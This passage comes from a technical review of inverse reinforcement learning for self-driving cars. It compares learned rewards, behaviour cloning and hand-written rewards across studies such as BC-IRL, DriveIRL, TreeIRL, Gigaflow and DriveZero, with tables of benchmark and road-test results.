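3. It calculates how a change in the reward would have changed the policy's improvement, and adjusts the reward to bring the policy closer to the expert.

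Cloning contributes only the loss, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning. The policy explores states outside the demonstrations, so the reward has to guide it back.

In the first experiment, a point had to move to the centre of a plane. Four demonstrations together formed an X. The researchers then discarded the trained policies and used each learned reward to train a new policy from starting positions that didn't overlap with the old ones. The average squared final distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL, 0.36 with exact maximum-entropy IRL and 0.53 with AIRL. There were only three training runs, and the last two figures varied widely between them. With three times as much training, AIRL's reward brought the point to within 0.08. The reward's peak was therefore close to the right place, but the policy had trouble finding it.

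The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals in a cube with 20 cm sides, and the tests used larger cubes. In the largest, about 95% of the goals lay outside the original cube. *BC-IRL* reports these success rates:

| What the robot used in the test | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
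| BC-IRL reward, new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's original policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL's original policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Cloned policy | 86% | 56% | 35% |

In the largest cube, a new policy trained on AIRL's reward did no better than the clone, even though only the new policy had trained in the test setting. A policy trained on the BC-IRL reward succeeded more than twice as often as the clone, so how a method learns its reward can determine whether that reward is useful. Neither task involves driving, where the right action also depends on other road users and there is rarely a single goal to approach.

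### Events that careful drivers never show

Good drivers hardly ever crash, so their recordings contain little information about how bad a crash is. Suppose a driver chooses between braking hard and colliding, which has a reward c units lower. If c is 10, the maximum-entropy model gives a 99.5% probability that 100 such drives contain no collisions. If c is 1,000, the probability is practically 100%, so 100 drives without a collision can't distinguish the two penalties.

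A planner would act very differently depending on the collision penalty c. Suppose braking hard lowers the reward by 1, and carrying on has a 1% chance of ending in a collision. With c = 10, carrying on lowers the reward by only 0.1 on average, so the car carries on. With c = 1,000, it lowers the reward by 10 on average, so the car brakes. The penalty has to be chosen using something other than the recordings, as when Huang and colleagues fixed their collision weight by hand.

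An explicit constraint removes the need for an exact penalty. The planner maximises the learned reward only over policies whose expected total of some cost stays below a limit. If the cost is the chance of a collision and the limit is 0.1%, the car brakes in this example whichever penalty the analyst assumed. Lazzati and Metelli's method allows such constraints, and some of their grid simulations used them to keep the agent out of certain cells. In driving, Phan-Minh and colleagues applied a safety filter before their learned reward. However, a constraint doesn't determine which permitted option to choose, and it depends on the car forecasting the risk correctly.

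### Features that accompany good driving

A feature can also get a large weight because it happens to occur alongside good driving. Suppose most recordings come from a commuter road where drivers keep to the left lane because their exit is on the left. If the features include the lane but not the destination, the learned reward will favor the left lane. On another road, a car using this reward will move left even when its route doesn't require it.

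When recordings come from several sources, pooling them lets the largest source dominate. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) report a grid experiment in which three groups of experts took different paths to the same goal, and one group supplied most of the trajectories. Standard maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to that group's trajectories and partly failed to recover a useful reward.

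Their remedy keeps the groups separate and adds a penalty for each group:

penalty = ‖ E_group[f] − E_model[f] ‖²

The penalty is the squared difference between the group's feature expectations and the model's. It pushes the neural network that produces the features towards ones for which a single reward suits every group. In the commuter example, if a second group of recordings came from a road with an exit on the right, the left-lane feature would fit one of the two groups badly. The penalty would then favour another feature, such as the distance to the lane that the exit requires.

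In the grid, the new reward took all three paths into account. Ovinnikov and colleagues also learned rewards from simulated walking and running robots, then trained new policies after changing properties such as body mass and friction. As the change in mass grew, policies trained with the penalty did better on three of the five robots and no worse on the other two. The comparison favours the method somewhat because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot. The variety in these demonstrations came from random noise added to one expert's actions, so the test doesn't show how the method handles people with different habits.

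The method also assumes that all the groups share an underlying goal. If every recorded driver follows too closely, comparing groups won't reveal that this is a bad habit.

### A wrong model of how drivers err

Inferring a reward requires assuming how drivers turn their preferences into actions. Suppose half of the ten drivers who stayed off centre in the lane example were looking at their phones and hadn't noticed the offset. Without them, 5 drivers stay, 60 ease back and 30 return at once, and the maximum-entropy fit gives a penalty of 2.12 on squared offset. The original fit of 1.66 is more than a fifth too low because it counts the distracted drivers as content to stay off centre. If all ten were distracted, nobody would have chosen to stay, and the fitted penalty would grow without limit.

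Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't reveal people's preferences without assumptions about how they decide. A driver who always steers back to the lane centre might like the centre and drive well, hate the centre and always choose the worst available action, or have no preferences and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same driving. Recording the driver on more roads may not help, because someone who has the opposite preferences and always acts against them would behave identically everywhere.

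Preferring the simplest explanation of a driver's behavior doesn't help identify the driver's preferences either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. An explanation in which the driver has the opposite preferences and consistently acts against them needs a program almost no longer than the sensible one, and an explanation based on habit alone, with no preferences, can be shorter. They conclude that the analyst must add assumptions that observation can't supply. For driving, some of these are easy to accept, such as that most people don't want to crash. It is harder to say which small, regular departures from good driving are errors and which are preferences.

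Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine which mistakes in a standard model of the driver are harmless, meaning that the learned reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. With the maximum-causal-entropy model, the ranking is preserved if the analyst is wrong only about how noisily drivers choose. Any other error in the model can change it. If the analyst instead assumes that drivers always act optimally, any error in that model can change the ranking.

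The action-based model compares only the best route after each possible action. It tolerates more deviation from its assumptions if the learned reward only has to have the same best policies as the true reward. Drivers then need only take every action sometimes and the best action most often. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that drivers who follow the maximum-causal-entropy model can take a suboptimal action more often than the best one.

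The earlier example with three routes shows how this misleads an analyst. Suppose routes 1 and 2, which share a first stretch, each have a reward of −2.2, and route 3 has a reward of −2. Maximum-entropy drivers take the shared stretch 62% of the time because it leads to two routes. An analyst who fits the action-based model would conclude that routes 1 and 2 are each better than route 3 by 0.49, when they are worse by 0.2.

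A follow-up by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the errors on a scale from 0 to 1. If the analyst's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. The discount factor matters because a shaping term cancels only when the factor β is right. If the factor is off by 0.01, one hundredth of the potential remains, so a potential of 1,000 times the squared offset leaves a term of 10 times the squared offset, compared with a fitted penalty of only 1.66 in the lane example.

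These are worst cases, and they arise only if the analyst allows rewards with such enormous hidden terms. Allowing only weighted sums of squared offset and steering effort rules them out. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction, but note that it helps only if the true reward is among those allowed. In the lane example, the analyst couldn't tell from the recordings from 1 m whether the penalty was squared or absolute. Skalse and Abate also recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of data and examining the learned reward before using it, but they don't test these remedies.

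### Driving styles that average into nobody's reward

An analyst who models each driver correctly can still go wrong by fitting one reward to several kinds of driver. Suppose half the recorded drivers follow the car ahead at 10 m and the other half at 30 m. If the features are the gap and its square, the maximum-entropy model predicts a bell curve with mean 20 m and standard deviation 10 m. A planner that maximises the reward will keep a gap of 20 m, which none of the drivers chose.

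IQ-Learn is a method that learns the value of each action and derives the reward from those values. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, describes two other outcomes with this method. If the data contain equal shares of conflicting driving styles, the reward may settle arbitrarily on one or oscillate between them. If a few hostile drives are mixed with a majority of safe ones, the reward partly reflects the hostile driving, and the learned policy crashes more often than a safe driver would.

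The usual remedy is to learn one reward per driving style. An algorithm estimates which reward probably produced each drive, refits each reward to the drives assigned to it, and repeats both steps. With two rewards, it would separate the drivers in the example above into those who prefer 10 m and those who prefer 30 m. Huang and colleagues go further and learn a personal reward for each driver. Learning separate rewards takes more computation and leaves fewer recordings for each one. It also doesn't settle which style a self-driving car should adopt.

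Koev adds a term to the training objective that measures how the car's actions affect its neighbours, and lets the designer set the balance between the car's own progress and its effect on others. This steered the learned policy towards the chosen balance in two grids and a simulated intersection. All the demonstrators were simulated, and Koev specified the parts of the reward by hand, so the results don't show how well the method would separate the styles of real drivers.

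### Preferences that depend on the situation

One person may also want different things in different situations. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He examined whether people follow automated cars differently from human-driven ones. From Waymo's public recordings, they extracted 264 cases of a person following an automated car and 1,376 of a person following a human-driven one, each lasting at least 15 seconds on a straight stretch of highway. They divided the drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups and used IQ-Learn to find a reward for each group in each situation.

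At speeds of 12 to 16 m/s, the rewards learned for non-aggressive drivers were highest at a gap of 22 to 28 m behind an automated car, but 14 to 20 m behind a human-driven one. At 14 m/s, the midpoints of these ranges are headways of about 1.8 and 1.2 seconds. A planner that used the reward for following a human-driven car to predict how a driver would follow an automated one would predict much too small a gap.

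The difference is smaller in the raw data. Non-aggressive drivers kept an average headway of 2.75 seconds behind automated cars and 2.69 seconds behind human-driven ones. The non-aggressive drivers in the two situations may not be comparable, because the researchers sorted drivers separately in each. They classified 44% of the sorted drivers behind automated cars as non-aggressive, compared with 71% behind human-driven cars. A standard car-following formula fitted to each situation also gave significantly different desired headways in both driver groups, which is some independent support for a real difference.

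Wen and colleagues tested the rewards learned for drivers following automated cars by simulating the following car and comparing its gaps to the car ahead with the recorded ones.

| Method | Non-aggressive drivers | Aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | 0.204 | 0.212 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | 0.254 | 0.227 |
| Standard car-following formula | 0.273 | 0.259 |
| Neural network trained to reproduce gaps | 0.317 | 0.299 |
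| AIRL | 0.326 | 0.288 |

The test set contained only about 40 cases, and the researchers also used it to choose the best version of each model, so all the reported errors are probably somewhat too low. They also didn't test a reward learned in one situation on the other, which would have directly measured how much the change of situation matters.

It is also unclear whether the drivers recognised an automated car and kept their distance, or reacted to how it accelerated and braked. If they reacted to its movements, a single reward with a feature for the leading car's movements might fit both situations and could extend to a new kind of automated car. If they recognised the car as automated, the analyst would need recordings of people following the new kind to know what gap they prefer.

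## Do learned rewards beat cloning in driving tests?

Planners with a learned reward have usually outperformed cloned policies when researchers tested both in simulated traffic. Whether the reward explains this is much less clear, because the planners also differed in their safety checks, how they kept to the lane, or how much simulated training they had. The most detailed tests come from Motional, which has driven cars with two such planners on public roads in Las Vegas.

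### How DriveIRL chooses a trajectory

Phan-Minh and colleagues call the first planner DriveIRL. Other software supplies a map, a route, and the position and speed of nearby road users. DriveIRL then works in three stages:

1. A hand-written generator produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories. Each follows the route with a constant acceleration, from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and curves back to the lane centre if the car has drifted.
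2. A safety filter removes candidates that could end in a collision. It supposes that the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². The car must stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle ahead.
3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining candidates, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Under the filter's rule, a car following another at 10 m/s can hold its speed for the next second only if the gap is at least about 21 m.

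Only the scorer learns from human drivers. Its features include time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the largest jerk and sideways acceleration, and speed relative to the limit. Another feature combines the candidate with the car's movements over the past second. The network scores each feature and adds the scores using learned weights.

Training uses the maximum-entropy formula over the candidates, as in the earlier methods with sampled trajectories. The candidate closest to what the driver did serves as the demonstration. The loss is −(1 − P)² ln P, where P is the demonstration's probability. The factor (1 − P)² gives more weight to scenes the scorer gets wrong. For example, if three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. With the ordinary logarithmic loss, the penalty is about 6 times as large if the driver chose the third candidate as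 if the driver chose the first, and with the extra factor it is about 44 times as large.

The researchers split 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in total, into training, validation and test sets. The car drove straight in 90% of the scenarios and never moved in 29%, so the training data needed a correction of this kind. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2023) announced the public release of these recordings, as part of nuPlan, in *DriveIRL*.

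The choice of demonstration also mattered. Training on the driver's exact trajectory, instead of the candidate nearest to it, lowered the comfort score from 0.840 to 0.553. No candidate looks quite like human driving, so the scorer may have learned distinctions that didn't help it rank candidates. When the researchers allowed potentially unsafe candidates to serve as demonstrations, collisions rose from 0.1% to 3.6% of test scenarios.

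### What the DriveIRL tests measured

In each simulated test, the planner drove for ten seconds while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed one feature at a time and retrained the scorer, using 1,000 scenarios for each comparison. Without the time-to-collision feature, the number of scenarios with collisions rose from 1 to 55, and tailgating rose from 1.5% to 7%. Removing the feature for the car's past movements had little effect on collisions but lowered the comfort score from 0.840 to 0.697.

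The learned reward still needed examples away from the driver's path. During training, the researchers randomly shifted the car's starting position, heading and speed, much as Pomerleau shifted his camera images. Without these shifts, the safety score fell from 0.925 to 0.850 and tailgating rose to 5.5%.

The main comparison used 3,000 other scenarios. The distance in the table includes a penalty for pointing in a different direction from the human driver.

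| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Distance from driver | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 | 0.1% |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 | 0.3% |
| Car-following formula | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 | 0.5% |
| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 | 16.1% |

The learned scorer drove much more like the human than the standard car-following formula did, but less comfortably. The difference in collisions was small, about nine scenarios against 15. Neither baseline is a cloned policy, so the experiment supports learning from drivers but doesn't test whether learning a reward is better than copying them.

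On the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route without the filter. A safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones. With the filter, the car drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all the takeovers were required by the rules. These distances are too short to tell whether the filter made the difference.

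### How TreeIRL searches for candidates

A fixed list of accelerations works poorly in some scenes. Most candidates may brake or accelerate too much, and the filter may remove the few good ones. *TreeIRL*, which Motional published in September 2025, therefore replaces DriveIRL's generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones.

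Every half-second, the simulated car can choose one of five values of jerk, from −2 to 2 m/s³. Over eight seconds, that allows about 153 billion sequences. The search samples them as follows:

1. Starting from the present, it repeatedly takes the action with the highest value of Q + 0.2√((N + 1)/(n + 1)), until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. Q is the action's average reward so far, N is the number of times the search has chosen any action from that state, and n is the number of times it has chosen this one.
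2. It simulates the rest of the eight seconds with the car-following formula.
3. It adds up the rewards and updates Q for each action along the way.
4. After 400 repetitions, it returns 100 trajectories, beginning with the branches it visited most.

The square root makes the search more likely to try actions it has rarely tried. After 100 choices from one state, an action tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.28, and an action tried once gets 1.42.

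In *TreeIRL*, a search produces 100 candidate trajectories using a reward that engineers wrote by hand. This reward penalises jerk, acceleration, departures from the speed limit, collisions and small gaps, with weights such as 0.05 on squared jerk and 10 on collisions. A scorer that uses a reward learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like trajectory. Roughly, the search finds a safe manoeuvre, such as slowing down, and the scorer determines how smoothly the car does it.

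### A cloned planner in the same simulator

Motional tested seven planners on 7,051 recorded 20-second scenarios from Las Vegas. The cloned planner was PBP (path-based prediction), a network that learned from recordings to forecast how road users move. Gigaflow was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, and Motional tested its own reimplementation of it. The collision column counts only collisions the tested car could have avoided by slowing down.

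| Planner | Collisions | Left the road | Progress | Comfort | Distance from driver (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following formula | 2% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 4.53 |
| Tree search alone | 1% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 3.82 |
| PBP (cloned) | 5% | 3% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 3.86 |
| Gigaflow | 1% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.38 | 8.44 |
| DriveIRL | 1% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 3.53 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 1% | 1% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 3.56 |
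| TreeIRL | 1% | 1% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 3.75 |

PBP, the cloned planner, had about five times as many collisions as DriveIRL did without its filter, although it was almost as comfortable and made slightly more progress. DriveIRL and TreeIRL are more similar to PBP than they first appear, because they also use it to interpret the scene and forecast other vehicles. They differ from it in the steps after that.

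DriveIRL's generator gives the scorer only trajectories along the route, which helps explain why PBP left the road more often. The scorer's training also excluded demonstrations that would have collided with another vehicle. Tree search alone matched DriveIRL's collision rate without using a reward learned from drivers, so the lower collision rate doesn't require one.

The most relevant test for generalisation used 134 scenarios in which another car suddenly cut in a short distance ahead. Motional had already excluded PBP, a cloned model, because of its earlier results, so this test doesn't measure how a clone would have done. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* names near-collisions and very aggressive merges as cases where cloning performs poorly.

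| Planner | Collisions in cut-ins | Comfort | Distance from driver (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 31% | 0.84 | 6.60 |
| DriveIRL | 34% | 0.86 | 5.50 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 16% | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| TreeIRL | 19% | 0.87 | 5.28 |

DriveIRL's learned reward did no better here than a search with a hand-written reward. Adding the filter halved DriveIRL's collisions but made the ride less comfortable. TreeIRL was almost as safe as the filtered DriveIRL and much more comfortable.

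### Miles between takeovers

Motional then drove four of the planners a total of 536 miles on public roads around Las Vegas, always with a safety driver. The takeover counts in the table are calculated from the distances *TreeIRL* reports.

| Planner | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover | Miles per uncomfortable event | Miles per case of slow driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 7.68 | 1.40 | No cases |
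| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.43 | 1.74 | 5.85 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 13 | 6.76 | 1.05 | 2.84 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.89 | 2.42 | 134.2 |

DriveIRL needed 25 takeovers for cars ahead and 12 for cars cutting in, while TreeIRL needed none for either. *TreeIRL* describes its system as about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL. That holds for following other cars, but across all safety takeovers the improvement was about twelvefold.

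Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement. When Motional re-simulated the takeovers, it found that a substantial number had not been needed to prevent a collision. The comfort results are more mixed in Motional's recordings of the cars' movements than in the judgements of the people on board. In the recordings, DriveIRL braked in a mildly uncomfortable way once in 64.3 miles, while TreeIRL did so once every 15.8 miles.

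DriveIRL and TreeIRL also used different software to smooth each chosen trajectory before the car followed it. DriveIRL used a slower program that accounts for the car's dynamics, and TreeIRL used a faster one. Motional had tested both programs with DriveIRL and with tree search alone, and kept the one that worked better for each type of planner. This was sensible, but it means the road test compares complete systems.

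### What the learned scorer contributed

Comparing TreeIRL with tree search alone best isolates the scorer's effect. Both run the same search with the same hand-written reward, but tree search alone follows the search's first choice, while TreeIRL uses the scorer to choose from the 100 trajectories. On the road, the scorer increased the distance between takeovers by a factor of 2.3. Each planner had only 15 takeovers, so if takeovers occurred independently, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.8. In the cut-in scenarios, the scorer reduced collisions from 31% to 19%.

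This is good evidence that learning from drivers improves on a hand-written reward, but it isn't evidence against cloning, because the scorer can itself count as a clone. If cloning treats each candidate trajectory as one action and learns the driver's choice with the same features and the logarithmic loss, its loss is exactly the maximum-entropy loss over the candidates. *TreeIRL* accordingly describes its scorer as a "learned classifier". The scorer differs from PBP in that it compares the likely results of whole trajectories instead of outputting a trajectory directly.

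Neither planner tests the lane-centring example, because engineers built in the preference for the lane centre. TreeIRL assumes that the car is exactly on a reference path, usually the lane centre, and its candidates differ only in speed. Later software corrects any sideways error. DriveIRL's scorer can choose between gentler and sharper ways back to the centre, but all the candidates return there. Phan-Minh and colleagues also removed recordings with lane changes or large departures from the lane, because they mainly wanted the planner to learn to follow other cars.

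A scorer also can't choose a trajectory that the generator never produced. This was a minor problem for the 2022 version of DriveIRL in ordinary scenes. Over six seconds, the best candidate was 0.31 from the driver's trajectory on the same distance measure as before, but the one the scorer chose was 1.22 away. Better ranking could have brought the chosen trajectory much closer to the driver's. In a sudden cut-in, however, the generator might produce no good candidate.

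### Controlled comparisons with cloning

To show that the learned reward is what improves generalisation, an experiment would have to give reward learning and cloning the same recordings, the same information about the scene and the same practice in simulation, then test both on roads, traffic or rare events that neither had encountered. No driving study discussed here meets all of these conditions, though several meet some.

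Canevaro and colleagues came close on the first two when they trained the same small network by cloning and by AIRL. AIRL did better only in reactive traffic, and only the AIRL policy was trained in simulation. The test also ran the trained policy directly instead of planning with the learned reward, so the simulation training alone could explain the difference.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested lane changes on a simulated three-lane highway where the gaps, speeds and reactions of other cars varied at random. The policy chose which gap to aim for and when to move, while conventional controllers did the steering. At the end of training, a policy trained with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) completed 99% of lane changes. A policy trained with four extra hand-written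 reward terms, including a bonus for success and a penalty for crashing, completed all of them.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which doesn't aim to recover a reusable reward, completed 95.5%, so most of the success didn't depend on recovering one. The only method that used cloning combined it with reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward, and it completed 41%. Reinforcement learning alone completed 46%, so the low figure may be due more to that stage of training than to cloning. The demonstrations came from a program that knew how the other cars would behave, and the test traffic varied in the same ways as the training traffic.

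Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, included a plain clone in a test far from the demonstrations. They recorded a simulated car driving four times from near one point to a goal about 14 m away. For the test, they started the car anywhere in a 40 m by 40 m square, facing a random direction. In unfamiliar places, the cloned policy seemed to act at random, and some cars that started close to the demonstrations but faced away from the goal never reached it. A planner that looked at most 3 m ahead, using a learned reward and a learned estimate of later rewards, reached the goal from many more places.

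The clone learned from only four drives, while the other method also involved practice in the simulator. In a companion experiment, Han and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed how a small remote-controlled car used it. The car learned from a single recorded drive around a track and practised in simulation. The table shows how far it strayed from the demonstrated path over its best five laps.

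| Method | Average deviation | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| Same reward, used by a planner | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| Reward trained together with a planner | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

The first two rows use the same learned reward, so planning with it reduced the average deviation by about a third, after some tuning by hand. The reward was still informative because the policy had never learned to match the demonstration. Planning with a learned reward can therefore work better than using the policy trained alongside it, but no clone drove the real car, so the experiment doesn't show how either compares with cloning.

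*GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether learned rewards generalise to new situations, although it concerns predicting other drivers. The method learns a maximum-entropy reward over a grid and uses it to propose paths, which a supervised network turns into exact trajectories. Pei, Shi and colleagues compared it with DSP, a supervised predictor that encodes the scene similarly. When they marked part of a junction as closed, DSP still predicted that the car would drive through it, while GoIRL predicted another way. They show this in selected scenes and give no success rate.

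On ordinary scenes from the Argoverse benchmark, the best of GoIRL's six predictions ended 1.17 m from the true position on average, compared with 1.22 m for DSP. QCNet, a stronger supervised predictor, reached 1.07 m, while a combination of several GoIRL models reached 1.13 m. The argument for the learned reward therefore depends on the closed junctions, where there is the least evidence.

Other experiments isolate the effect of the reward but don't compare learned rewards with cloning. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) kept the forecasts of other cars fixed and changed only how the planner scored its options. Learned weights produced significantly more human-like driving than weights an expert tuned by hand. The maximum-entropy method was only marginally better than the maximum-margin method, as in the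 studies of route choice.

Tests on different roads have mostly compared IRL methods with one another, as Wu and colleagues did at roundabouts and merging roads. Results can vary greatly between methods. *Density Matching Reward Learning (2016)* tested rewards for three driving styles in new scenarios on a simulated track. Its own method averaged at most 0.1 collisions, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 2.2. The maximum-entropy method produced identical results for the safe, fast and tailgating styles, so its reward apparently did not capture the differences between them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* warns that recovered rewards may not transfer to other road layouts or traffic densities. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than the effects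 of local congestion or faulty sensors in the recordings.

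## Does a driving reward have to be learned from people?

An engineer can also write the reward by hand and train a policy in simulation, where it encounters rare states that recordings lack. In Motional's ordinary scenarios, tree search with a hand-written reward collided as rarely as DriveIRL did. Since 2025, policies trained entirely on hand-written rewards have set records on several driving benchmarks, so a reward is worth learning only if it offers something that a hand-written one doesn't.

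### Adding a written reward to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined cloning with reinforcement learning at Waymo. They used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their policy maximises

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the drivers' actions

The second term is the usual cloning objective, and λ sets its weight. The reward consists of two penalties. One starts 1 m from another vehicle and grows by 1 per metre as the gap closes. The other starts 1 m inside the road edge and grows at the same rate, up to 2. A car 0.4 m from a van and 0.5 m inside the edge therefore gets −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1. The reward has no terms for lanes, comfort or progress. The policy learns these aspects of driving through cloning where recordings are plentiful, and the reward guides it where recordings are scarce.

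Lu and colleagues found difficult scenarios by training a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if a Waymo planner drove them again in simulation. The table shows results after training on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure means the vehicle collides or leaves the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the driver |
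|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenarios, the combined method failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 55% less often than cloning. Adversarial imitation also trains in simulation, so simulation training alone doesn't explain the improvement over it. Across all scenarios, however, the combined method was no safer than adversarial imitation and covered less distance. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large increase in failures.

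The other road users repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined policy, and 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the car after the car had left its recorded path.

The study supports giving a policy an explicit reward, but engineers wrote this reward as two short formulas instead of inferring it from driving. With the same reward and no cloning, the policy swerved, accelerated abruptly and made little progress, so cloning the recorded driving contributed something the reward left out.

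### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy without human driving data. They used self-play, in which a policy practises among copies of itself. Their simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 road users on a map, including cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one neural network. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight chips, and costs roughly $8,000, or about $5 per million km.

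The table lists the main terms of the reward, with the weights the researchers used for cautious driving.

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | −3, and a further −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | −3 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −1 |
| Discomfort | −0.05 for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded |
| Lane position | About 0.004 less per second at 1 m off centre than at the centre |
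| Moving forward along the lane | Up to +0.0025 per second |

Other terms discourage reversing, driving against the traffic and wasting time. Without discounting, a collision at 10 m/s is penalised as much as driving a metre off centre for about 17 minutes. The lane penalty depends mainly on absolute offset, one of the two forms in the lane example that could not be distinguished using the drives from 1 m.

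Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew most of the reward weights at random for each simulated road user and gave them to the network as inputs, so they didn't have to choose one set of weights before training. The same network can drive cautiously, keep to one side of the lane or run red lights, depending on the weights it receives.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* also proposes adjusting those inputs until the policy drives like a recorded driver. That would be a form of inverse reinforcement learning, with hand-written features and weights fitted to people. It would also avoid solving the forward problem again for each set of weights, because the network has already learned to drive under a wide range of them.

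The policy set records on three benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, where the previous best was 92.2. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of about 44,000 scenarios, compared with 4.59% for a cloned policy. But its path was an average of 5.87 m from the human driver's, compared with 2.26 m for the clone's.

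In long simulations among copies of itself, the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents. Traffic made up of identical drivers is easier to predict than real traffic. None of the tests involved cameras or a real car. Motional's reimplementation left the road far more often than the company's other planners, so other teams may find the result hard to reproduce.

Policies trained by self-play can also generalise to new scenes similar to those they trained on. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), policies collided in 0.44% of 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes, compared with 0.38% of the training scenes.

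### DriveZero

DriveZero, which Xiaomi's autonomous-driving team presented in September 2026, learns in two stages. A teacher called DriveRL first learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, where it receives the exact positions of other road users. A second network, which has only camera images, then learns to copy the teacher's trajectories. While the drive continues, the teacher's reward at each moment is

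r = h + g + (q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆) / 110

Here h is −1 for a new collision and 0 otherwise, and g is a one-time bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal. Leaving the road ends the drive with a penalty of about 2, depending on speed. The six q scores run from 0 to 1 and rate lane crossing, distance from the centreline, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A drive lasts 110 moments, or 22 seconds, so perfect scores throughout add up to 1.

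Multiplying the scores stops good performance on one from making up for poor performance on another. If the centreline score falls to 0.5 and the other five are perfect, the product is 0.5, whereas the average would be 0.92.

DriveRL takes its starting scenes from human recordings and bases its goals on places the driver later reached, but no term in its reward favors following the driver's path. It scored 90.0 on nuPlan's hard scenarios with replayed traffic, while replaying the human driver's own trajectory scored 86.0. Among the planners the team compared, the best one trained on human demonstrations scored 77.5.

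The team also tested which trajectories best train the camera network. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned trajectories, the network scored 93.9 when trained on human trajectories and 93.6 when trained on DriveRL's. The score rose to 94.4 when DriveRL also drove to goals the human hadn't chosen. The written reward helped here because it could be used to produce examples for routes nobody had recorded, which is also the main attraction of a learned reward.

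Xiaomi has since put DriveRL on a small fleet of cars and demonstrated it on a crowded urban road. The team gives no distance or takeover rate for these drives, so nobody can compare them with Motional's.

### A scorer that learns written rules

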